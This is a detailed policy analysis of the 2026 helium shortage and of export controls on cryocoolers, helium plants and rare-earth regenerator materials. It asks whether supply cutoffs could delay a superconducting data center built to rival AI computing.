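Dow Jones reported in June that the feared helium crunch had never come, but in October CBS described American industry as short of helium and "desperate for answers". Timing partly explains the difference. In June a peace agreement seemed possible, and buyers could expect to need their stocks for only a few more weeks. By October those stocks had been shrinking for another four months with no end in sight.

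The reports also cover different buyers. Dow Jones wrote about large chipmakers with contracts, while CBS wrote about American industry in general, including companies with less money and lower priority for deliveries. The shortage has had some effect on smaller chipmakers. Marketplace reported in November that Polar Semiconductor in Minnesota said one of its three helium suppliers had restricted deliveries. But Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, said in the same article that she had not heard of any chip plant shutting down.

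Some users can do without helium, which leaves more for those who cannot. Goodin lists hydrogen as a substitute for some lifting, argon and nitrogen for welding, and argon and hydrogen for diving. These three uses make up 30% of American helium use, slightly less than Qatar's share of world supply. Not all of these users can switch. Hydrogen is too flammable for party balloons, for example, though sellers could sell fewer of them.

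### Hospitals, laboratories and cryocoolers

Older MRI scanners are vulnerable to a long shortage because their magnets sit in large helium baths. Imaging Technology News reports that each scanner holds about 1,500 liters and that American distributors began rationing. But the article promotes scanners that need almost no helium, and it describes lost access to scans only as a possibility. Hospitals get priority for deliveries, and a scanner with a working cryocooler loses very little helium. The greater danger is a breakdown that boils off a magnet's whole bath while helium is scarce.

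The shortage gives scanner makers another reason to move away from large helium baths. Philips is seeking American clearance for a helium-free version of its 3-tesla scanner (Yesil, 2026, *Helium-Free 3T MRI Scanners Target Clearance*). A 3-tesla magnet is twice as strong as an ordinary hospital scanner's, so it is harder to keep cold without a bath. MRI's share of American helium use should fall as hospitals replace their old machines.

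The effect on laboratories is harder to assess because few of them are covered in the news. Halperin's 10% price rise is a mild case, since Northwestern still had a supplier willing to deliver. Laboratories that buy liquid helium and let it boil away are the most exposed, as they were in 2006 and 2022. A group that recovers 90% of its helium buys only a tenth as much, so even if the price tripled, it would pay less than a group without a recovery system paid before the war.

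No owner of a cryocooler or closed helium plant appears to have reported stopping a machine in 2026 for lack of helium. This is weak evidence, because such owners are few and get little press coverage, but it is consistent with the small quantities involved. The 0.6 cubic meters of helium in a PT425 would cost about $7 at the 2025 base price and $22 at three times that price. A new buyer without a contract would have more trouble getting helium than an existing owner, because distributors serve their established customers first.

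## Export controls on coolers, helium and rare earths

The war in the Gulf cut off helium incidentally. Governments have also deliberately restricted coolers, helium and rare earths, though not to limit superconducting logic. The United States and its allies require licenses to export some coolers because quantum computers use them. Russia and China restricted helium exports in 2026 to protect their own factories and hospitals, and China also controls exports of some rare earths used in regenerators.

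### US entry 3A904

The US Commerce Department keeps a list of goods that may need a license before they leave the country, and each entry has a code. Entry 3A904 covers two kinds of cooling equipment:

- systems rated to remove at least 600 microwatts of heat at or below 0.1 K for more than 48 hours
- two-stage pulse tube coolers rated to stay below 4 K and to remove at least 1.5 watts at or below 4.2 K

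The 600-microwatt limit catches large dilution refrigerators. Superconducting logic has no use for 0.1 K, so only the pulse tube limit affects it directly.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, added the entry on September 6, 2024, in *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), a rule that also covers quantum computers, chipmaking tools and metal 3D printers. The bureau based the limit for complete systems on what companies were already selling. It reasoned that laboratories tend to use the weakest systems for basic research and the strongest to develop larger quantum computers, but admitted that the distinction "is not clear-cut". Its explanation gives the limit as 600 milliwatts, which is a thousand times too high and evidently a misprint. All the bureau's stated reasons for 3A904 concern quantum computers.

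An exporter needs a license for every foreign destination. Licensing officers presume approval for a group of mostly allied countries and denial for groups that include China and Russia. They decide applications for other countries case by case, considering whether the equipment could add to the military potential of a country in the denial groups.

The license requirement has few exceptions. The main one is new and covers countries that have adopted equivalent controls on the same item. Narrower exceptions cover some temporary exports, government use, basic software and technology, and replacement parts. The parts exception can allow repairs to an existing pulse tube even where a new cooler would need a license.

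The law firm Arnold & Porter calls the result a "plurilateral" regime, meaning one run by a group of like-minded countries. The older Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on military and dual-use goods, requires unanimous agreement, so Russia, as a member, can block new controls. The bureau says it will still try to add these items to the multilateral list.

A related entry, 3E901, covers the technology for developing and producing these coolers. Under American law, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export. The bureau feared that applying this rule strictly would be "devastating" to quantum research, where more than half of American degrees go to temporary residents. It therefore issued a general license that allows companies to share quantum technology with employees from China and other restricted countries. The employer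 must report each year what it has shared, and must report the departure of any such employee within 30 days.

### Which coolers need a license

The table applies 3A904 to the main models, along with an older entry for nuclear equipment, 1B231, which covers some large helium refrigerators.

| Equipment | Cooling at about 4 K | 3A904 | 1B231 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumitomo RDK-101D (GM) | 0.2 W | No | No |
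| Sumitomo RDE-418D4 (GM) | 2.0 W | No | No |
| CSIC Pride (GM) | about 1.5 W | No | No |
| Older 1-watt pulse tubes | 1.0 W | No | No |
| Sumitomo 1.5-watt pulse tube | 1.5 W | Yes, exactly at the limit | No |
| Sumitomo RP-222B3S (pulse tube) | 2.0 W | Yes | No |
| Cryomech PT425 (pulse tube) | 2.7 W | Yes | No |
| Cryomech PT450 (pulse tube) | 5.0 W | Yes | No |
| Sumitomo RJT-100 (GM-JT) | 9.0 W | No | No |
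| Sumitomo pulse tube with JT stage (prototype) | 9.0 W | Unclear | No |
| Fermilab's helium plant | 625 W | No | Probably |
| Fullcryo's standard helium plants | 160–1,400 W | No | Probably |

It is unclear whether the prototype needs a license, because its pulse tube only chills the helium for the Joule-Thomson (JT) stage. If the pulse tube could remove 1.5 watts of heat at 4.2 K by itself, it would need a license as a component.

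The biggest gap in 3A904 is that it does not cover GM coolers, even though one model, the RDE-418D4, removes more heat than the 1.5-watt limit and uses less electricity than a comparable pulse tube. The bureau does not explain the omission. A likely reason is that builders of quantum computers prefer pulse tubes for their low vibration, while most GM coolers at 4 K go into hospital scanners, so controlling them would have meant licensing a standard hospital part.

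Both limits also apply to each unit separately, so a builder who needed 1 kilowatt of cooling could buy 1,000 one-watt pulse tubes instead of 371 PT425s without needing a license under 3A904. There would be little reason to do this while GM coolers are available.

Another American entry, 6A002, includes closed-cycle coolers that work below 218 K and have a rated mean time to failure of more than 2,500 hours. It lists them under components that support optical sensors, such as infrared cameras, so an ordinary cooler for a computer should fall outside it, even though the technical description alone would fit most of the cryocoolers in the table.

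The chips face stricter rules than most of the coolers. Entry 3A001 has long covered digital superconducting circuits in which a gate's delay multiplied by its power is less than 10⁻¹⁴ joules. A junction that releases 10⁻¹⁹ joules per switch is far below that limit, so the entry would cover almost any useful superconducting processor. The 2024 rule added ordinary silicon (CMOS) chips designed to work at 4.5 K or colder. That would include silicon support chips placed beside the superconducting ones, but not support chips designed only for 77 K, where imec plans to put them.

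### Helium plants and the tritium rule

Nuclear export controls cover large helium refrigerators because of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that increases the yield of nuclear weapons. One way to separate tritium from ordinary hydrogen is to distill liquid hydrogen at around 20 to 25 K, which takes a powerful refrigerator.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, about 50 countries that coordinate nuclear exports, lists "hydrogen or helium refrigeration units" that can cool to 23 K or below and remove more than 150 watts. The United States and the EU both list them under entry 1B231. Japan and Britain belong to the group and control the same equipment.

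It is less certain that the rule covers a refrigerator for a computer, because refrigerators are listed under a heading for tritium plants "and equipment therefor". The heading could mean that a refrigerator needs a license only if it is meant for a tritium plant, or that any helium refrigerator meeting the two numerical criteria needs one, since the same machine could serve either purpose. A cautious exporter would assume the broad reading or ask the licensing office for a ruling.

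On the broad reading, nearly every plant large enough for a superconducting data center would need a license. Even Fullcryo's smallest standard model, at 160 watts, is just over the 150-watt limit. Smaller plants might also exceed it, because the entry does not give the temperature at which to measure cooling power. By the Carnot formula, removing 150 watts at 23 K takes the same ideal work as removing about 28 watts at 4.5 K, so a plant rated at 100 watts at 4.5 K could exceed the limit if run at 23 K.

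No cryocooler in the table comes close on either measure. The RJT-100's 9 watts at 4.2 K would be equivalent to about 53 watts at 23 K. Together, 500 GM coolers would remove 1 kilowatt, but each would still remove only 2 watts. The rule therefore gives buyers who want to avoid licensing a reason to use many small coolers and accept the higher electricity bill.

A nuclear rule is also poorly suited to restricting computers. Licensing officers ask whether the buyer might use the refrigerator for nuclear weapons, and a data center operator could probably show that it would not. The rule does give a government notice of each sale. China has belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group since 2004, so Fullcryo's exports should face a similar check, but the group's rules do not limit what Fullcryo sells inside China.

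Helium plants could also reduce the effect of 3A904 on quantum computers. A central plant like the one Hansen and Tatkowski propose would replace the pulse tubes, though the dilution refrigerators would still be subject to the 600-microwatt limit.

### Japanese and European rules

American export controls apply to goods that come from the United States and to some foreign goods with enough American content. A cooler that Sumitomo builds in Japan for a Chinese customer is mainly a matter for the Japanese government.

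Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry began requiring export licenses for quantum computers and for silicon chips designed for extreme cold in September 2024. It added coolers for quantum computers with effect from May 2025. The Japanese limits are probably the same as the American ones. The U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security describes its rule as the product of long discussions with partner countries, and only countries with equivalent technical limits qualify for its new license exception.

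If the limits match, Sumitomo needs a license to export its 1.5-watt and 2-watt pulse tubes but not its seven sizes of 4 K GM cooler or the RJT-100. The unlisted models are best suited to superconducting logic, and Sumitomo may be the only manufacturer of GM-JT coolers. Japan could close most of the gap on its own by adding GM and GM-JT coolers to its list.

Japan also has a "catch-all" rule for unlisted goods. An exporter must apply for a license if it knows, or the ministry tells it, that the goods may contribute to weapons. The ministry could use this rule to stop a particular shipment of GM coolers to a military laboratory. Blocking a shipment to a commercial data center would be harder to justify.

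In Europe, Spain and France introduced national controls on quantum equipment first, and Britain followed in April 2024 with rules that closely resemble the later American ones. The EU added quantum computers and cryogenic cooling systems to its common control list in November 2025. This mainly affects European makers of dilution refrigerators, such as Bluefors and CryoConcept. Bluefors' pulse tubes come from Cryomech, so exporting them from the United States also requires American permission.

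### Russia's helium permits

On April 14, 2026, six weeks after the war in the Gulf began, Russia put helium on a list of goods that companies cannot export without permission. The order, Decree No. 404, lasts until December 31, 2027, according to *Helium added to the list of goods subject to temporary export licensing*, an entry in Global Trade Alert's database of trade measures.

Russia's prime minister or a deputy decides whether to permit helium exports, based on proposals from the Industry and Trade Ministry, according to Interfax's *Russian govt brings in temporary authorization procedure for helium exports* (2026). The only general exemption is for the Eurasian Economic Union, which consists of Russia, Armenia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The government says it wants a stable supply for Russian industry, including makers of optical fiber.

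The legal basis for Russia's helium export controls predates the shortage. The Moscow Times' *Russia Introduces Helium Export Controls Amid Global Shortage* (2026) traces it to an order protecting the economy from Western sanctions, which President Putin signed shortly after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. It also identifies China as the largest buyer of Russian helium.

Because officials decide on individual exports, Russia can supply friendly buyers and refuse others without announcing anything. It does not appear to have published how many permits it has granted. The controls mattered mostly to Asian buyers, above all China, because of the American and EU import bans.

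### China's export ban

China banned helium exports three months later. People's Daily Online's *China imposes temporary export ban on helium* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Commerce and the customs administration announced the ban on July 10 under the foreign trade law, and that it took effect immediately. According to China Economic Review's summary, *China bans helium exports amid global shortage* (2026), the Chinese magazine Caixin blamed the war and Russia's export controls for the shortage that China was trying to relieve.

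The Chinese rule is stricter than the Russian one because it has no permit procedure. Sputnik's *中国对氦气实施临时禁止出口管理* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency, mentions no exemptions or end date, only that the authorities would announce any changes separately.

On July 16 Commerce Ministry spokesman He Yadong called the ban temporary and said the ministry would adjust it as supply and demand changed at home and abroad. The spokesman also said it complied with World Trade Organization rules, according to Xinhua's *Китай скорректирует экспортный контроль над гелием в зависимости от изменения спроса* (2026). Those rules allow temporary export bans to relieve critical shortages of essential products. China does not seem to have announced a change since, so the ban was probably still in force in early December.

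China has little helium of its own to withhold. The Oregon Group, a website for mining and energy investors, reports that China imported 84.4% of its helium in 2025. With Goodin's figure of 3 million cubic meters for Chinese production, this implies that China used about 19 million cubic meters and imported about 16 million. The Oregon Group also reports that Russia supplied more than half of the imports, which would be at least 8 million cubic meters, or close to half of Russia's output. A Russian refusal to sell helium to China could therefore do far more harm to China than China's ban could do to any other country.

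The ban keeps helium in China, which makes it slightly easier to fill a plant there, but builders of superconducting computers in other countries lose a minor supplier. The ban probably does not stop CSIC Pride or Fullcryo from exporting refrigerators, even if a compressor contains some helium when it ships, because customs offices normally classify a charged compressor as machinery. A foreign buyer would have to get the plant's separate first fill of helium from a country other than China.

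### The American designation

The United States responded by supporting producers instead of limiting exports. On October 23, Energy Secretary Chris Wright designated helium a critical material, as announced in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Designates Helium as Critical Material to Strengthen American Manufacturing* (2026).

The Energy Act of 2020 grants the power to make this designation. The Department of Energy's earlier notice on steelmaking coal (2025) sets out the legal test. The material must not be a fuel, its supply chain must be at high risk of disruption, and it must have an essential function in at least one energy technology. The designation has no fixed end date.

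Helium now qualifies for the department's list. The 2023 version excluded it because factories use it up during production and it does not end up in the product. In 2026 the department emphasized that semiconductor production often has no workable substitute for helium. It also blamed limited refining capacity and slow permitting for holding back American output.

St. John reports that the designation makes more federal financing available to helium producers and increases government monitoring of the gas. Helium is the 20th material on the list, and the only other gas is fluorine. The US Geological Survey put helium on its separate list of critical minerals in 2018 but later dropped it because domestic supply seemed secure.

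Audrey Robertson, the assistant secretary responsible for critical minerals, called helium a potential "single point of failure" and named quantum computing, supercomputing and superconducting magnets among the uses that need a reliable supply. A company building superconducting logic in the United States could cite her statement when asking the government for help getting helium.

The designation does not stop American companies from selling helium abroad. Ordinary helium-4 has no entry of its own on the American control list, so most buyers can get it without a license, except for sanctioned countries and companies and buyers with certain military or weapons uses. Helium-3 does have an entry because of nuclear weapons concerns, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls it too. A builder who wanted to use helium-3 to make a cooler more efficient would therefore face export licensing as well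 as scarcity.

An American ban on helium-4 exports would require a new rule and would hurt allies first, because the United States is now the largest supplier to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan.

### Chinese rules on regenerator materials

China introduced its rare-earth controls in two rounds, and the materials in a 4 K regenerator fall under both.

| Element | Use in a 4 K regenerator | Chinese export rule | Status in early December 2026 |
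|---|---|---|---|
| Gadolinium | Oxysulfide ceramic for the coldest end | License required since April 2025 | In force |
| Terbium | Added to the ceramic to cover 6–8 K | License required since April 2025 | In force |
| Holmium | Holmium-copper spheres | License requirement announced in October 2025 | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
| Erbium | Erbium-nickel spheres | License requirement announced in October 2025 | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |

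The April 2025 round of controls covers seven elements, both as pure metals and in alloys, oxides and other compounds. Chinese exporters must apply to the Commerce Ministry case by case. The controls have no end date and have stayed in force throughout the trade talks with Washington, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

The October 2025 round would have added holmium, erbium and three other elements. It also included controls on processing equipment and technology, and on some products that foreign companies make from Chinese rare earths. In November 2025, China suspended these measures for a year, just before the license requirement for holmium and erbium was to take effect. The suspension was part of a deal that followed a summit between Presidents Xi and Trump, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls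 until January* (2026).

On November 9, 2026, China extended the suspension by two months, one day before it was due to end. Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) links the short extension to negotiations on a broader trade deal. As of early December, holmium and erbium can still leave China without this license, but cooler makers can count on that only until January 10.

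If the suspension ends, the controls would probably first affect the Japanese firms that turn the metals into regenerator spheres. These firms would need Chinese licenses for new holmium and erbium, as they already do for gadolinium. The controls would affect Sumitomo and Cryomech later, when stocks of finished spheres ran down. CSIC Pride buys its materials inside China and would not need an export license.

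The rules on foreign-made products threaten finished coolers less. The published lists concentrated on magnets and on sputtering targets, which factories use to deposit thin films. A cold head from Japan would probably not have been covered, even if it contained a kilogram of Chinese holmium.

The suspension has given cooler makers more than a year to stockpile both metals, but how many have done so is unknown. If each new 4 K cold head uses a kilogram of holmium, a year's output would need 5 to 15 tons. That would be at least half of world production by Terada's estimate, which suggests that either the higher estimate from NIMS is closer to the truth or many coolers contain less than a kilogram.

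Since helium plants have no regenerators, China's rare-earth controls put pressure only on the smaller machines that 3A904 and the tritium rule mostly miss.

### Enforcement and evasion

There appears to be no public record of a prosecution or fine for exporting a cooler in breach of 3A904. The entry is only two years old, investigations often take longer than that, and the United States does not routinely publish licensing decisions on individual products. The lack of cases is therefore weak evidence that exporters are obeying the rule. Buyers outside quantum research also have much less reason to break it, because they can legally use GM coolers instead.

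The United States has closed that gap for some Chinese buyers through its Entity List. Selling almost any American product to an organization on the list requires a license, even if the product has no control entry of its own. In May 2024 the Commerce Department added 22 Chinese organizations because of their work on quantum technology. An American company would need a license to sell any of them even a small GM cooler. The same cooler from Sumitomo's factory in Japan would usually be outside American jurisdiction.

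The clearest sign of evasion concerns helium. The Oregon Group, which writes for investors, reports that some Russian helium continued to reach Europe through China after the EU's 2024 import ban, and that Chinese re-exports to Europe rose between 2024 and 2026. It has not shown that particular shipments broke the law. Its account is plausible because refined Russian helium is chemically the same as any other, so a European buyer has to rely on the seller's documents for its origin. If Chinese customs officers are enforcing the July ban, they have also closed this route.

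Rare earths for regenerators would be even easier to smuggle, because the spheres for one cooler weigh about as much as a bag of sugar. No reported smuggling case seems to involve them. Holmium and erbium have had no license requirement to evade, because China suspended the planned requirement before it took effect.

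## Whether a cutoff could stop a superconducting data center

Today's export controls don't cover most of the equipment that a superconducting computer needs, but governments could tighten them. A stricter cutoff would work only if it targeted a chokepoint, meaning an input that a few suppliers control and that a buyer cannot replace, stockpile or do without in the time that matters. It would affect new and existing machines differently, because a new machine needs a refrigerator and a full charge of helium, while one already running needs only spare parts and enough helium to replace what leaks.

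### Five tests of a chokepoint

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains why governments can regulate AI through its chips. A few companies dominate key steps in making them, sellers can refuse to supply a physical product, and regulators can measure computing power. Large clusters are also hard to hide because they draw a lot of electricity.

Work on economic coercion puts more weight on how the buyer can respond. In *How to Fight an Economic War*, Fishman (2026) sets three conditions for such coercion. One country or a group of close allies must hold a near monopoly, usually close to 90% of the market. The buyer must have no short-term substitute, and the cutoff must hurt the target far more than the country imposing it. *Global Supply Chains and Critical Infrastructure*, a textbook chapter, adds that the industries using the input must depend on it.

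Combined and adapted to superconducting computers, these conditions give five tests:

1. The suppliers are few and would act together.
2. The buyer cannot do without the input.
3. Substitutes and stockpiles come too slowly to help.
4. Governments can see transfers and stop them.
5. The harm to other users is bearable.

A large market share doesn't always give a supplier a chokepoint. In January 2020 the United States bought about three quarters of its medical masks from China, and it ran short when China kept its masks for its own use. But American factories quadrupled their output of N95 masks within a year, so Fishman doesn't count masks as a chokepoint. Sumitomo's share of the market for MRI coolers may not give it a chokepoint either.

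Mertens, in *Geoeconomic Power and Vulnerability*, argues that chokepoints belong to individual products, even within one company. Sumitomo fits this pattern, since it may be the only maker of GM-JT coolers but has a Chinese competitor in ordinary GM coolers. Mertens also distinguishes chokepoints based on technology, which would include refrigerators, from those based on local raw materials, such as helium and rare earths.

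The table gives rough estimates of how soon each cutoff would affect a machine that gives off 1 kilowatt at 4 K.

| Cutoff | New machine | Machine already running |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, the US and Europe withhold refrigerators and parts from China | Delay of up to about two years | Trouble within months for GM coolers without spares; several years for a well-stocked plant |
| Exporters withhold helium from China | Little or no delay | Three months to eight years, and only if the owner can get no helium at all |
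| China withholds rare earths from Japan, the US and Europe | No delay with a helium plant; a shortage of coolers after perhaps a year | No effect for many years |

### Refrigerators withheld from China

If Japan, the United States and Europe stopped selling China any 4 K refrigerators, including the GM coolers that current rules leave out, a small Chinese machine would hardly be affected. A machine that gave off 10 watts of heat would need seven GM coolers. PostQuantum's *China's Quantum Supply Chain*, an article by the quantum consultant Marin Ivezic, reports that CSIC Pride (now called CSSC Pengli) makes about 1,000 a year.

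A 1-kilowatt machine would need about 670 coolers, or eight months of CSIC Pride's entire output. The company also has to supply scanner makers, so a builder who could get only a quarter of its output would wait almost three years. A helium plant from Fullcryo would be quicker if it worked as advertised. The estimate of up to two years' delay allows for a first plant that needs long repairs or a partial rebuild.

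The cutoff would matter more for a large program. By imec's figures, matching a million of Nvidia's H100 chips would take 50 machines and 50 kilowatts of cooling in total, which would require 13 of Fullcryo's 4,000-watt units. If the arithmetic in each machine gave off 5 to 10 kilowatts of heat, the program would need 63 to 125 units. At 4.5 K, 125 units would have more than three times the combined capacity of the Large Hadron Collider's refrigerators. There is no public evidence that Fullcryo can build that many units quickly, so a program of this size could be delayed by several years.

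A machine that already runs on imported GM coolers depends on regular servicing. Suppose it has 10% more coolers than it needs and their service dates are spread evenly over the 10,000-hour interval. Within about six weeks of a cutoff, a tenth of the coolers would be due for service, which would use up the margin. Many cold heads run past their recommended interval, and local workshops can rebuild them, so the machine would probably keep running much longer. An owner who expected a cutoff could also buy spare cold heads in advance.

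A helium plant has fewer parts that wear out, but some of them are harder to copy. A broken turbine could stop a plant whose owner had no spare. Most owners would presumably order spares with the plant, especially if they feared a cutoff, and could then run it for years.

In September 2022 the US Treasury barred Russians from receiving various quantum computing and cryogenic refrigeration services, according to Lawfare. It is unclear whether the ban stopped any Russian machine.

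### What happened with dilution refrigerators

The closest precedent is the attempt to keep dilution refrigerators out of China. PostQuantum reports that China had no manufacturers of these machines in 2021 and at least ten by 2024–2025. American officials began reviewing quantum technology for export controls in 2018, six years before the main rule took effect. CSIC Pride's founder, Chen Jie, said the company's parent group approved a project on refrigeration for quantum computing in 2018 as well.

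Chinese machines have since passed the American control limit of 600 microwatts at 0.1 K. QuantumCTek, a company in Hefei, began delivering a 450-microwatt model in 2023. Less than two years after the rule, Anhui News' *China's First Single‑Core High‑Cooling‑Power Dilution Refrigerator Unveiled* (2026) reported that the company's newest model removes 1,700 microwatts, nearly three times the limit, with deliveries due to start in the second half of 2026.

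RUSI's *Export Controls Accelerate China’s Quantum Supply Chain*, a 2025 commentary from a British defense institute, explains why controls helped these companies. Their biggest problem had been persuading laboratories to choose an unproven local supplier over an established foreign one. Once foreign suppliers could no longer sell to the laboratories, the laboratories had to buy locally and help the new machines succeed. Chen, who called the US Entity List the "Honor Roll", told an interviewer that orders poured in after the United States added CSIC Pride to it.

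The precedent has limits. PostQuantum found no published vibration data from any Chinese maker and at most two to three years of operating experience. Many published specifications describe an empty refrigerator, without the heat from cables and working qubits. PostQuantum also found no Chinese pulse tube that gets cold enough, so Chinese makers may still depend on pulse tubes from the United States and Japan.

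A builder of superconducting logic could avoid that last problem by using GM coolers or a helium plant, both of which Chinese companies already sell. In this respect, a cutoff aimed at superconducting logic would be weaker than the one aimed at quantum computers.

### Helium withheld from China

A helium embargo looks more promising at first, because China imports about 85% of its helium. *Beyond export controls* (2026), by the consultancy Trivium China, adds that the country has no state helium reserve. It says Russia supplied 40% of Chinese imports in 2025, while The Oregon Group puts Russia's share at more than half.

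Russia would therefore have to join the embargo, which is unlikely. If Russia stayed out, China would still have roughly 6 million cubic meters of helium a year from Russia and 3 million from its own wells. Filling a 1-kilowatt plant would take less than 0.1% of that. Even if Russia joined, China's own production could fill 400 such plants a year.

A country with no helium wells would be more vulnerable to a cutoff, but it could extract helium from air. A large air-separation plant, like those that supply oxygen to steelworks, takes in about 500,000 cubic meters of air an hour. If it captured all the helium, it would collect enough to fill a 1-kilowatt machine in about four months. Real equipment would capture less, and the helium would be expensive, but a government that wanted only one fill might accept the price.

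Helium production is also likely to spread to more countries. MEED's *Oman LNG announces helium project* (2026) reports plans for a plant at Sur, on the coast outside the Strait of Hormuz, that could produce 1,000 tons a year. That is about 6 million cubic meters, as much as Canada produces now and enough for the first fill of 800 machines.

How long a running machine could last without new helium depends on how much it leaks. If a machine needs 2,000 liters to operate and its owner keeps another 8,000 in reserve, the reserve would last eight years at a loss of 1,000 liters a year, about ten months at 10,000, and about three months at 30,000. A broken pipe could empty the system in less than an hour, and an owner with no separate stock would then have to find a complete refill.

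A lack of helium could realistically stop a machine only if an accident during an embargo caused the plant to lose its helium. The government imposing the embargo could not count on such an accident, and ten old MRI scanners would hold enough helium to refill the plant.

### Rare earths withheld by China

China could also use its position in rare earths against foreign builders. It refines roughly 90% of the world's supply, so it passes the first test more clearly than any group of cooler makers or helium exporters. Fishman estimates that a typical new rare-earth mine takes nine years to reach production. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested that the United States could break China's hold on the supply chain in two years.

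The metals in regenerators could take longer than most to replace. In *The Burn and the Choke*, Camba (2026) expects new supplies of heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium to grow slowly, because these metals are hard to separate and have small markets. Holmium and erbium have even smaller markets, so investors have little reason to build a refinery for them. Gadolinium may be easier, since Canada has conditionally approved a plant in Kingston, Ontario, to refine it.

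A cutoff would not stop a large machine, because the helium plant that cools it has no regenerator and so needs no rare-earth spheres. Builders of smaller machines would be affected only when stocks of finished spheres ran out. The table puts that at a year, but this is a guess because the size of the stocks isn't public. After that, cooler makers could recover metal from worn-out cold heads. If each of the 40,000 or more Sumitomo coolers in hospitals contains a kilogram of holmium, together they hold at least 40 tons.

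A running cooler does not consume its regenerator. Servicing mainly replaces seals and valves, and well-made spheres can go back into use.

China's leverage would be greater in a wider dispute. If Japan stopped selling coolers to China, China could stop selling holmium and erbium to Japan, which could hurt Sumitomo's hospital business. Camba notes that China's rare-earth controls in October 2025 helped persuade the United States to suspend a rule extending US restrictions to foreign affiliates of listed companies. Japan would have to consider the risk of retaliation before restricting coolers for a kind of computer that does not yet exist at scale.

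### The case for controlling refrigerators

Supporters of control can point out that only a few companies have a long record of building helium plants, and that the most experienced, Linde and Air Liquide, are European. The Dutch company ASML makes by far the best machines for printing the finest circuit patterns, and the Hoover Institution suggests that cryogenics could become as important to quantum computing as ASML is to chipmaking. An article from the institution recommends that allies coordinate before one quantum computer design becomes dominant and determines where its suppliers are located.

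The timing would also favor early action, because governments could agree on rules before any company had a large business to lose. No large superconducting computer exists, and at the challenging growth rate that Holmes plots, chips as complex as imec's would not arrive before the early 2030s. Fishman warns against tightening restrictions step by step, because the target starts looking for alternatives as soon as the first restriction appears. The six years between the first American review of quantum technology and the main rule gave China plenty of warning.

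A short delay could still be valuable. Camba cites an estimate that the computing performance of the leading American AI systems doubles about every nine months. At that rate, a builder delayed by two years would face competing systems about six times as powerful as those the machine was meant to match.

Spare parts offer another kind of leverage. An owner who relied on Linde or Sumitomo for repairs would have a reason to respect any conditions attached to the sale, such as inspections. This works only if the foreign companies keep selling. Banning the sale might delay the first Chinese machine but would give up this leverage, so a government that wanted to be able to stop a machine later would do better to let China buy foreign plants with long service contracts. Fishman makes a similar distinction between using economic pressure to weaken a rival now and holding it in reserve as a threat.

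The supplier countries might not agree on which to do. CNAS's *Quantum's Industrial Moment* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, describes a growing divide between the United States and its allies, especially in Europe, where governments want more independence in technology. It also warns that broad American tariffs can cut companies off from supplies and revenue. But these countries adopted similar quantum controls between 2024 and 2025, and they could add GM coolers and computer-sized helium plants to those controls.

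Chinese cooling plants are the hardest problem for supporters of a cutoff. Supporters can reply that Fullcryo has not published a reliability record and that a computer needs far more dependable cooling than a laboratory does. This is a good reason to expect a difficult first few years, but the argument would weaken with every plant Fullcryo builds, and a ban would send the company more customers.

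### The case against, and who else would be hurt

Opponents can argue that a cutoff would fail because a builder needs only a small amount of any supply. The equipment for a 1-kilowatt machine would be a small order for the MRI industry. A GM cold head weighs roughly 20 kilograms, and 500 of them with their compressors would fit in a few shipping containers.

Coolers could also reach the builder through hospitals. If a country's scanner makers and hospitals imported 1,000 coolers a year, diverting one in ten would supply a 1-kilowatt machine in five years, and diverting one in four would do so in two. Exporters could limit this by requiring a named hospital for each cooler and the return of old cold heads. These checks would inconvenience hospitals without depriving them of equipment, and a shortfall of several hundred returned cold heads would be a useful warning of diversion.

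A complete ban on coolers would do more damage. A hospital that could not replace a failed cold head might lose its MRI scanner's whole helium bath. Chip factories depend on the same industry for their cryopumps, so a ban could delay repairs there too. The harm would be bearable only if licensing officers approved ordinary medical and industrial orders quickly.

Helium licensing could not protect other users as well, because the gas has no serial number and a distributor can sell the contents of one container to many customers. If Western and Gulf exporters cut off China, it would lose up to about 10 million cubic meters of helium a year. That is more than 1,300 times the amount needed to fill one superconducting machine, so the loss would fall mostly on other users, and the machine's builder could still get enough helium from the remaining supply.

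Trivium warned early in the 2026 shortage that smaller Chinese chip factories could run out of helium within weeks, since few of them keep large stocks or recycle the gas. It estimated that leading factories elsewhere in Asia could last up to six months. No factory is publicly known to have closed because of the long disruption, but a deliberate embargo could last longer and leave buyers fewer alternatives. Laboratories and poorer hospitals would probably run short before a well-funded computing project did, because richer buyers can outbid them.

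The embargo would cost exporters little, since China's helium imports are worth about $190 million a year at the 2025 base price. But even that loss would be hard to justify, because the embargo would hurt hospitals and ordinary chip factories without stopping a superconducting data center.

The case against a helium cutoff is much stronger than the case for it. The arguments for and against refrigerator controls are more evenly balanced, because controls could delay a large program by years but probably could not prevent a first machine. How long they would stay effective is less certain. A Lawfare article expresses doubt that broad quantum controls can preserve an American lead for more than a decade, partly because talent and hardware have already spread across many countries. The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to helium refrigeration, because it is a much older technology.

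### Finding a machine instead of blocking it

A government that cannot keep others from getting the equipment might still learn who has it. *Weaponized interdependence*, an encyclopedia article on the work of the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, describes two powers of a state that controls a hub in a global network. The state can deny others access (the "chokepoint effect") and gather information from what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect").

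Orders for helium plants would be the best source of information. If Linde took about fifty years to install its 500 plants, it averaged about ten a year, few enough for officials to check every buyer. Each plant also needs a large delivery, months of installation and the manufacturer's help to start up. The nuclear rule on helium refrigerators may already require exporters to report many of these sales. Foreign governments would not have similar information about plants that Fullcryo sells inside China.

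An order for a refrigeration plant would not show what the plant was for. In *Cold Facts*, Fullcryo offers the same series of refrigerators for accelerators, fusion magnets, quantum laboratories and astronomical detectors, and offers its liquefiers for natural-gas fields. CSIS's *Building Quantum-Ready Infrastructure* says future quantum data centers will also need helium-4, rare earths and cryostats. As more quantum data centers open, large orders will become less unusual.

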